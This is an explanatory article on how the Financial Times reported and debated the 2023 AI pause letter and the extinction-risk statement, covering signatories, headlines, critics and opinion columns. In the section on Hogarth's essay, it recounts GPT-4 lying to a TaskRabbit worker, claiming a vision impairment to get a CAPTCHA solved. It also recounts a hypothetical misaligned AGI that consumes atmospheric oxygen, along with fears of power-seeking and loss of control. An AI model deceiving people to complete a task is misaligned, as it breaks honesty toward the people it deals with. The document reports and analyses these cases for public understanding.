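# How the Financial Times covered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

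## What did the pause letter and the extinction statement say?

The pause letter and the extinction statement are public appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from the spring of 2023. Two American non-profits wrote them and collected signatures from scientists, company heads and public figures. In the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. In its single sentence, the signatories place the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Reporters at the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, covered both appeals, and the paper's columnists and outside contributors argued over them.

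Both appeals came during a hurried half-year in AI development. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger large language model (a program that learns to write by training on vast amounts of text), in March 2023. Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today" and a manager at Google proclaimed a "Code Red", as Struckman and Kupiec recount in *Why They're Worried* (2023). For years a fairly small group of researchers had warned that far more capable systems might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Politicians had mostly not taken up this warning. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea a few months before the extinction statement.

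### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Musk Foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

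The letter began by complaining of poor planning and said AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. It then asked four questions. Two concerned problems that readers in 2023 could already picture, machines spreading propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two concerned nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. The institute said that "unelected tech leaders" should not settle such matters, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the more confidence they should need. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to agree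 limits on the growth of computing power, and the institute replied, "That point is now."

In the letter, the institute then asks every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once and to wait at least six months before resuming. It does not define that phrase, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that its meaning was unclear. In its published answers to questions, the institute suggested using the total computation that goes into a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough proxy for a model's power. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 without the customary details of how it was built, as Akhil pointed out in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (2023), so outsiders had no official figure on which to base the threshold.

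The letter called for a pause of at least six months, and the institute named no condition that would end it. In its answers to questions, the institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would help build the political will for them.

The pause was also to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". These conditions matter because a lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Each lab therefore has reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop, and a promise that nobody can check does little to change that. The letter contains no scheme for checking compliance, though a later item on tracking highly capable systems and "large pools of computational capability" comes close. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

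During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal court. No one had a method for meeting that standard with a large language model. The institute's footnote to the phrase cites a much milder principle from the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

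The institute drew the limits of its request with some care. Companies could go on selling the systems they already had, and most AI research could continue, though the institute wanted it redirected towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and "aligned", meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intend. Alongside this it set out a programme for governments:

- regulators dedicated to AI
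- oversight of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic, and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

None of these depends on a pause, so a reader could support them all and still think the pause unworkable. The institute cited restraint on human cloning and on the modification of inheritable human genes as precedents. In its answers to questions, it also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

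### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. The center reported in *AISN #28* (2023) that it ran technical research, gave other researchers free computing power and advised governments that year. The signatories of its 22-word statement want reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks.

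The extinction statement proposes no measures and does not specify who should act, by when, how AI might cause extinction or how likely that is. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at one in two. It calls for AI risk to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is not quite the same as claiming that the three dangers are equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the statement itself.

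The Center for AI Safety kept the statement short deliberately. In a brief preamble, it explained that experts were discussing many risks from AI but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones, and that a succinct statement might overcome this obstacle. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that the others know it too. A scientist who privately worries about extinction but expects ridicule has less to fear once several hundred colleagues have signed. The list of names matters more for this purpose than the argument, and a longer statement would give more people a reason not to sign.

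Hendrycks gave much the same account to reporters. He said that long statements can bury their message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He told The New York Times that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. A week after publishing the statement, the center said in its newsletter that misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation also needed attention. It backed proposals from researchers who study present harms, including making developers legally liable for what their systems do.

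### Who signed

Most newspapers singled out Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, from the March list of signatories. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, as did Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a few heads of smaller AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute's page now gives a total of 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 in the letter's first two months, which does not match the institute's count.

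The pause letter's early list of signatories was unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. The institute then tightened its checks. The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem with the extinction statement by confirming each signature by email or personal contact. Its list was also far shorter, with more than 350 names on the day of release, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

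The May list made news because of the names at its top. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, had just left Google and felt free to speak. He and Bengio signed alongside the heads of the three leading AI labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell and Mostaque signed again. Musk and Wozniak were not on the list at its release, and neither were any leaders from Meta, Facebook's owner, an absence the center pointed out in its press release.

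Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the extinction statement had no nuance at all, but that it didn't call for a pause either. He suspected that lab heads liked it because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. That is a guess about motive, but a lab head who signed the letter in March would have been promising to stop work, and the May statement required no commitment. This also made the statement easy to sign for people with no AI models to sell, including climate scientists, philosophers and a former president of Estonia.

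Signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with it. In the weeks after publication, Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many signed to get the attention of regulators and the public. The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, so it cannot represent all 31,810 signatories, but it gives reason not to count them all as believers in existential risk.

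### What the labs did

No lab paused in response to the letter. In September 2023, when the six months were up, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), an anniversary review by the institute's executive director, concluded that the companies had if anything sped up.

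Tegmark nonetheless counted the letter a success, because it had made alarm about AI "socially acceptable" and politicians had begun to ask hard questions. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, disagreed, telling Axios for *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Governments became more active that year, with hearings in the US Senate and a British summit on AI safety, but ChatGPT's popularity and the extinction statement also encouraged this, and nobody can cleanly separate the letter's effect from theirs.

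By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### AI safety and AI ethics

Much of the quarrel over the two appeals was between two groups that both worried about AI. The AI safety camp mainly fears losing control of very capable future systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do any intellectual task people can. The AI ethics camp mainly worries about harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety camp to the writers Nick Bostrom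 and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics camp to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. The labels are a convenience, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) acknowledges, and the concerns overlap. The pause letter's first footnote cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models that is a standard text of the ethics camp. The paper's four listed authors promptly rejected the letter. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it.

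Roytburg and Miller later examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. By the same keyword-based sorting, though, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published on both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to classify some 3,500 papers and found that 95 per cent did not engage substantially with the other side. Only 32 were openly hostile. The two camps therefore rarely engage with each other in the research literature, whereas a reader who knew them only from the press in 2023 would have expected far more fighting.

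### Kinds of FT article

Both organisations list the FT among the outlets that covered their appeals, in Akhil's newsletter for the letter and in the center's review of 2023 for the statement. The paper published several kinds of pieces on the subject, and some are stronger evidence of its position than others.

In a news report, staff journalists describe what happened and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. They use their own judgement in choosing whom to quote, how high in the article to quote them and how to describe them. A staff column is an FT journalist's argument, published under that journalist's name. It does not commit the newspaper, whose collective view appears in unsigned editorials. A satirical column is also by a staff writer, but the writer may say the opposite of what they believe, so a line quoted from it is not evidence of their view until the reader has worked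 out the target of the joke.

Guest essays are by outside writers, who may be investors in AI companies or campaigners against them. FT editors choose and edit the essays, but the views are the writer's own. In an interview, the journalist chooses the questions and framing, but the claims are the subject's. A podcast mixes these forms, since a staff presenter may report, comment and question several guests in one episode. Licensed partners such as The Irish Times also republish some FT reports, and their editors may change a headline or trim the text, so the wording can differ from the FT's final version.

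## How did the FT's news reports present the two appeals?

The FT reported the pause letter on 29 March 2023, and The Irish Times republished the report under licence as *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI*. The republished text looks like an early version, because the reporters write that the British government "will publish" a policy paper that Wednesday. Newspapers often add reactions to a story during the day, so a later FT version may have included people who are missing from this one.

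### The report of 29 March

Elon Musk's name opens both the headline and the first sentence. Further down, the reporters mention that Bengio and Russell topped the list of signatories. Both scientists had advised on the drafting, while Musk had only signed. But Musk was by far the most famous signatory, and Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), in TIME, also led with him.

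The FT reporters gave readers grounds for caution about Musk. In the fourth paragraph, they say he is one of the Future of Life Institute's biggest funders. Eight paragraphs later, they say he co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and has since become critical of it. Readers have to connect these facts themselves to see that a major donor to the letter's publisher had a quarrel with the company whose model set the threshold for the pause.

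The other names in the report come mostly from business and technology: the co-founders of Apple, Pinterest and Skype, the founders of Stability AI and Character.ai, and engineers and researchers at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and DeepMind. The reporters add that none of the first 1,000 signatories "described themselves" as OpenAI staff, a careful wording because people supplied their own job titles. Perrigo reported that Sam Altman's name had briefly appeared on the list, and warned that TIME could not verify every signature. The syndicated FT report has no such warning, though the list did contain false names.

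In their first sentence, the reporters describe a pause on "the development of advanced artificial intelligence systems such as OpenAI's GPT". The institute's request was narrower: a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The reporters correct this in the fifth paragraph by quoting the demand and its conditions. Unlike Perrigo, they leave out the institute's assurance that it did not want to halt AI development in general.

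The FT reporters also introduced the phrase "arms race". The institute had written of a "dangerous race" towards ever larger models. The reporters put only "dangerous" in quotation marks, added "arms", and attributed the whole phrase to the signatories. An arms race normally means states building weapons against each other, while the letter was about companies competing over products.

The FT's report is much milder than the letter on what might go wrong. The reporters mention employment, public discourse and "ultimately" humanity's ability to keep up, and they quote the institute's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". They omit the letter's questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation, all of which Perrigo quoted. Someone who read only the FT's report would have learned that well-known people thought AI was moving too fast,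 but could easily have missed the institute's worry about existential risk.

All four long quotations in the syndicated text come from the letter, and it quotes no critics, signatories, labs or outside experts. Perrigo's TIME report quoted two people, both signatories. The writer Gary Marcus said that companies had lost interest in responsibility just when it was most needed. Simeon Campos, who runs the safety start-up SaferAI, argued that nobody can manage the risks of a system if its inventors do not know what it can do. TIME's report was therefore more favourable to the letter than the FT's. Two days later, Reuters reported objections from researchers whose work the institute had cited.

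The FT report ends with regulation. Britain planned to ask existing regulators to develop a consistent approach to AI, without giving them new powers or money. The EU was preparing a law with fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's global turnover, whichever was larger. This context is useful because the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop, and neither plan, as the reporters describe it, involved stopping anyone from training a model. But the reporters leave out the institute's list of measures for governments, such as auditing and legal liability, so readers cannot use the report to compare those measures with the British and European plans.

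### How many people signed?

The FT reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter "within hours of its publication". That phrase makes the support look more spontaneous than it was, because the letter was dated 22 March and the institute had been asking people to sign it before its release.

The figure was soon out of date. Reuters put the total above 1,800 on 31 March. One signatory wrote on a personal blog that it had reached 30,000, not far below the institute's present total, by 5 May (Wjst, 2023, *Call for an AI moratorium*). If the blog is right, nearly all the growth came in the first five weeks.

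Journalists kept using the early numbers. On 30 May, Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) in The New York Times still described a letter that "more than 1,000 technologists and researchers" had signed in March. The news agency AFP, in a report published by the Irish news site The Journal (2023), wrote of Musk "and hundreds of others". These figures make the letter look at most a few times larger than the extinction statement, which had about 350 signatories. By then the letter had more than eighty times as many names as the statement, though the two totals measure different things because anyone could sign the letter.

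### Between the two appeals

On 29 March, the FT also reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had cut staff from their "responsible AI" teams, which advise on the safety of consumer products. Its reporting on the pause letter covered these cuts in half a sentence. The companies said they remained committed to safe AI. According to DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Cutting Down on Ethics*, experts told the FT that the cuts were worrying because researchers were discovering possible abuses just as millions of people began to try the tools.

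The FT's news pages covered the AI ethics camp's main concern that day in a separate story. The experts in it were criticising the companies and had no quarrel with the letter. Readers who saw both stories could have taken them as evidence that companies were speeding up while laying off the people paid to slow them down. Fortune combined the two subjects in the headline of Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023). Many in the ethics camp would have rejected that pairing, because they thought the letter distracted from the harms those teams worked on.

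In May the FT published a profile of Geoffrey Hinton, who had just resigned from Google. The Irish Times carried it under licence as *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023). Existential risk is much more prominent in the profile than in the March report. Hinton calls it "quite conceivable that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and says that until recently he had thought the danger was a long way off. He also talks about misinformation, lost jobs and a widening gap between rich and poor that could make society more violent.

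The only other people quoted in the profile are Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter. They discuss Hinton's character and way of working rather than test his claims about AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, is mentioned only as having shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. A profile needs an opposing view less than a news report does, but this one gave readers one side of a scientific disagreement without indicating that LeCun was on the other.

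The profile does not mention the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. He told the American broadcaster NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here" (Fortune, 2023). In the profile, he makes a related argument that Google could not be expected to hold back once Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology on the market. Hinton was therefore alarmed about the technology but doubtful about the pause. This combination is hard to find in coverage that sorted people into supporters and opponents of the letter.

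### The headline of 30 May

The FT covered the extinction statement on the day it came out, in Cristina Criddle's *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’* (2023). The headline is the part that most people see, but reporters often do not write their own headlines, and a headline cannot show whom Criddle quoted or how the text qualified the claim.

The FT's headline quotes the statement but adds the verb "rivals". The signatories had asked for a "global priority", which is about what governments should work on, while "rivals" is about how large the danger is. Someone who thinks nuclear war is a much greater threat than AI would disagree with the headline but could still sign the statement, on the grounds that governments have spent decades on arms control and have barely started on AI.

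The FT's editors had some grounds for the headline, although it went beyond the statement. The signatories referred to "other societal-scale risks", which puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and few people would ask for equal priority for a trivial threat. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, encouraged the stronger reading and went at least as far as the FT. Its press release also had a headline that overstated the statement, and it quoted Robert Oppenheimer on the atomic bomb and Hendrycks calling for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into avoiding nuclear war.

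The headline overstates the comparison, but it also softens the statement by replacing "extinction" with "threat to humanity". Mass unemployment or a war fought with autonomous weapons might count as a threat to humanity without killing everyone.

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement and was surprised by the coverage. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published on 1 June, he complained about the headlines in The New York Times and on the BBC, both with the word "extinction". He does not believe that AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a risk to take seriously without panicking, and he thought matching the effort spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar".

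Schneier's complaint about American and British headlines is not good evidence against the FT's. He did not mention the FT, and he accepted the comparison that its editors had sharpened, so its wording suits his view better than the headlines he criticised. Those headlines were not unfair to the statement, since calling for a risk of extinction to be reduced implies that the risk exists. Schneier admitted as much, writing that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than to the comparison. His case does show that at least one well-known expert among the signatories rejected the claim that made the statement news.

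### Who was doing the warning?

The FT's headline attributes the warning to "AI executives". The Center for AI Safety had put "Top AI Scientists" in its own headline and named Hinton and Bengio before any company head, although the chief executives of the leading labs come first in its list of notable signatories further down. The Irish Times, which had used the FT's report in March, ran a report from the news agency PA the same day, *Mitigating risk of 'extinction' from AI technology should be 'global priority'* (2023). The BBC's report that day was titled *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*.

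| Headline from | Who warns | What they warn of |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | "Top AI Scientists" | Extinction risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" |
| Criddle, FT | "AI executives" | A threat to humanity that "rivals" pandemics and nuclear war |
| Roose, New York Times | "Industry Leaders" | AI poses a "Risk of Extinction" |
| BBC | "experts" | AI "could lead to extinction" |
| The Irish Times, from PA | "experts" | Reducing the risk should be a "global priority" |

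PA's headline is the only one of the four from news organisations that keeps the statement's actual claim. It is also the dullest.

Whether a report emphasises scientists or executives affects how far readers trust the warning. A scientist who warns about a field may have little to gain from it. A warning from company heads about their own products is more surprising, but it also invites the suspicion that they are advertising. Roose noted the oddity that the executives were arguing for tighter rules on a technology many of them were "furiously racing to build". Executives are the natural subject for a business newspaper, but readers who saw only the FT's headline would not have known that the two most cited computer scientists in the world had also signed.

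Hendrycks explained the executives' presence by telling Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and that people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Roose also reported that the center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to the big labs, where some employees signed. His account puts the scientists before the companies, the reverse of the order in the FT's headline.

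### Where were the critics?

Reporters on deadline could still include sceptics in their stories of 30 May, and several did. The BBC said in its fourth sentence that others considered the fears overblown. Roose gave a paragraph to unnamed sceptics who thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. He followed it with a longer reply from the other side and noted that LeCun had not signed. AFP went furthest by naming a critic, Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and had called the pause letter "dripping with AI hype". It quoted material she had already published, so it did not need an interview to include her the same day. However, her remarks were about the March letter and chatbots in general, so AFP had no named critic of the new statement either, and PA included no critics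 at all.

Leaving out critics matters more in coverage of the extinction statement than in coverage of most announcements. The center said it wanted to show how many experts took the risk seriously, but a list of supporters cannot show how many experts disagreed. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told the Columbia Journalism Review a week later that scientists and policy experts had "significant differences of opinion" about whether machine superintelligence would ever arrive, and how soon. He still thought the warnings were useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously.

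In mid-June the FT quoted a named critic, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a company that builds language models. According to Fortune, he told the paper that a pause was "not plausibly implementable" and called debating a takeover by superintelligent AGI "an absurd use of our time". Gomez had a commercial interest in the first point, since a pause could have stopped Cohere from training larger models. His second point was about public attention, and the ethics camp had been making that argument since March from a very different position.

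## What did FT columnists and guest writers argue?

The FT's opinion writers gave the pause letter's critics more space than its reporters had. Between the end of March and June 2023, the paper published two columns by John Thornhill, a guest essay by the investor Ian Hogarth and a satire by Robert Shrimsley. Only Hogarth backed the letter, in a single sentence. All three writers were more interested in who should restrain the AI companies and why the companies would not restrain themselves.

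### Three kinds of alarm

Thornhill, who founded Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups, published his first column on 30 March, a day after the FT reported the letter. The Irish Times republished it under licence as *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train*. He begins with the technology's promise, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise annual global output by 7 per cent. He then separates three things that he thinks the public debate had confused with one another.

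Thornhill gives three explanations for the alarm about AI. The first is moral panic, which he finds the easiest to dismiss. People have feared almost every new technology, and Church elders once opposed Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod for interfering with the "artillery of heaven". The second is money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit lab that promised to collaborate on safety, but in 2019 it switched to a structure that let it raise venture capital, and it became more closed as Microsoft invested. Thornhill adds that some of OpenAI's critics are rivals who would gain if it slowed down. The third, which he considers the most important, is that serious experts who know the latest systems well are worried.

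The suspicion about rivals had some basis in the letter's wording. The pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI would have had to stop while other companies kept training until they caught up. The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes this objection and points out that many of those companies employed people who had signed. Tegmark told Reuters that he found it "quite hilarious" to hear that Musk was trying to slow the competition, since Musk had no part in drafting the letter. That answers the charge about Musk's motives, but not the objection that the pause would have favoured OpenAI's rivals. The advantage would have been modest, though, because a six-month pause would have gained rivals about six months.

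A competitor of OpenAI could still be right about the danger, so motive is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. Thornhill does not explain how the experts think a loss of control might happen, so his case rests on their standing, but LeCun had the same standing and disagreed with them.

Thornhill wants independent institutions that can audit the companies' algorithms and "restrict their use", but he does not call for the pause. The institute had asked for both audits and a halt in training. Under Thornhill's proposal, auditors could take a dangerous model off the market but would have no say in whether its maker trained a bigger one.

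### The critics of the letter

In the same column, Thornhill credits Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, with some of the first warnings about bias in the company's models. He then writes that the letter's signatories had "amplified the alarm". But Gebru and Mitchell criticised the letter the next day in a statement with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots". The four agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they said they had proposed in 2021. They wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR.

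Bender also accused the institute of misusing her research. It had cited the paper to support the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* quoted her reply that the risks she had described "have never been about ‘too powerful AI’". She said they were about power in the hands of a few people, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to public information and the environment. Tegmark told Reuters that when the institute cited someone, it claimed only that the person endorsed that particular sentence, but Bender denied endorsing it.

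Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another critic whom the institute had cited, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats, because it could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She was worried about both present harms and future catastrophes, so the dispute is hard to divide between the two. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, feared that exaggerated claims would lead companies to lock down their models even more, making security risks harder to address.

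According to Vice, the early list of signatories falsely included Altman, LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Bill Gates's signature was also fake, and that Altman's name reappeared even after the institute had tightened its checks, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. The institute stopped displaying new signatures while it worked through the backlog. Although irrelevant to whether a pause was wise, the fake names were damaging because much of the letter's force came from who had signed it, and people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust the list.

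### Hogarth's case for slowing down

Hogarth's guest essay of 13 April, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), makes the fullest case for restraint of the four pieces. Hogarth acknowledges both the fake signatures and the objections of the cited researchers. The finance site Today in the Markets reposted the essay and the two later columns, and the reposted texts may differ in places from the FT's final versions. The passage Longreads excerpted from Hogarth's essay is identical in the repost.

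Hogarth starts from the possibility that AGI is close. He admits that estimates range from a decade to half a century or more, but a prominent researcher told him at a dinner in February that it was possible "from now onwards". He prefers the term "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world around it. The computation used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and he argues that abilities can jump as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on the bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth.

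He then argues that the companies are racing. DeepMind raised $23 million in 2012, whereas by his count at least eight organisations had raised a combined $20 billion by 2023. He knows many of the people involved and attributes three motives to them: they believe success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that it would go better in their own hands, and they want a place in history. Many admit privately that they have no way to slow down together.

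Hogarth argues that safety research is far behind. For a report in 2021, he and a colleague counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI labs. These researchers made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's, though the figures were two years old when the FT printed them. He calls most of the progress on alignment cosmetic, because developers have learned to keep some bad answers from the public without understanding the system that produces them. Physicists could show before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the bomb was almost certain not to set the atmosphere on fire, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a large language model.

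Hogarth borrows an example from Stuart Russell to explain how a machine could kill everyone without malice, because the people instructing it left something out. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, with by-products that are non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AGI devises a catalyst that meets every condition but also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Hogarth's evidence from existing systems is weaker. In a test before GPT-4's release, researchers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The test is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie to complete a task, but people had set the goal, so it does little to support the "power-seeking" that Hogarth mentions alongside deception.

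He also tries to answer the objection that China would win if Western labs slowed down. He argues that American sanctions on advanced chips would hold Chinese companies back, and that the Communist Party would be unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping. The second argument is a guess about politics, and it covers only private companies. The party might be willing to build such a system itself.

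Hogarth illustrates the disagreement over the letter with the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio signed it, while LeCun mocked it and called people with Hogarth's worries "doomers". Hinton was "somewhere in the middle", having said that extinction by a misaligned AI was "not inconceivable". That description was soon out of date, as the FT's May profile of him showed. Hogarth also gives DAIR's view that existentially dangerous AI is "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. He replies that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both. As common ground, he quotes a talk in which Gebru said that trying to build AGI was "inherently unsafe" and that developers should build well-defined systems instead.

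#### An island, Cern and hearings under oath

Hogarth would put narrow, useful AI through something like the trials for new drugs. He would set much stricter rules for God-like AI, like those for "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In a thought experiment he calls "the Island", experts would work on God-like AI only in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and no system could leave for commercial use until it was "provably safe".

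Hogarth's precedent is Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments have run jointly for almost 70 years without a profit motive. Cern is good evidence that states can share the cost and control of expensive science. But it has never had to stop anyone else from doing particle physics, and the Island would depend on a worldwide ban. Hogarth also says nobody can yet demonstrate in advance how these systems will behave, so his "provably safe" standard would be very hard to meet. Taken literally, his rule would keep AGI on the Island for a long time, which may be what he wants.

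He also makes more modest proposals. Governments could control access to the newest chips in 2023, before the labs trained models with up to 100 times as much computation. The labs could cooperate or merge. Legislators could question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build AGI and how confident they were of aligning it. They could also demand a full record of the security problems found in testing and let independent experts cross-examine the leaders. A government could have acted soonest on the hearings, because they need no treaty or new science.

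Hogarth disclosed a financial interest in the subject. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and was a small shareholder in Anthropic, which he described as "locked in the same race". He said he would no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, and he supported a plan to turn the leading labs into a Cern-like organisation. The plan would probably have cost him money on his Anthropic shares, but he also meant to keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or narrow AI, which might have done well under the rules he wanted.

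### One policy for two camps?

Thornhill (2023) returned to the dispute on 20 April, a week after Hogarth's essay, in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. He opened with the mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in 1964 that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. The founder of a leading AI company had told Thornhill that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to expect AGI by 2030.

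Thornhill now knew that the ethics researchers rejected the letter, and he contrasted them with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the likeliest result of building superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he wanted governments to consider air strikes on data centres that defied a ban. Thornhill called this "hyperventilating" and quoted Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and McMillan-Major, who warned of distraction by "a fantasised AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Choosing Yudkowsky made the gap between the two sides look as wide as possible, because he went much further than the 27,000 people who had by then signed a letter asking for a six-month pause.

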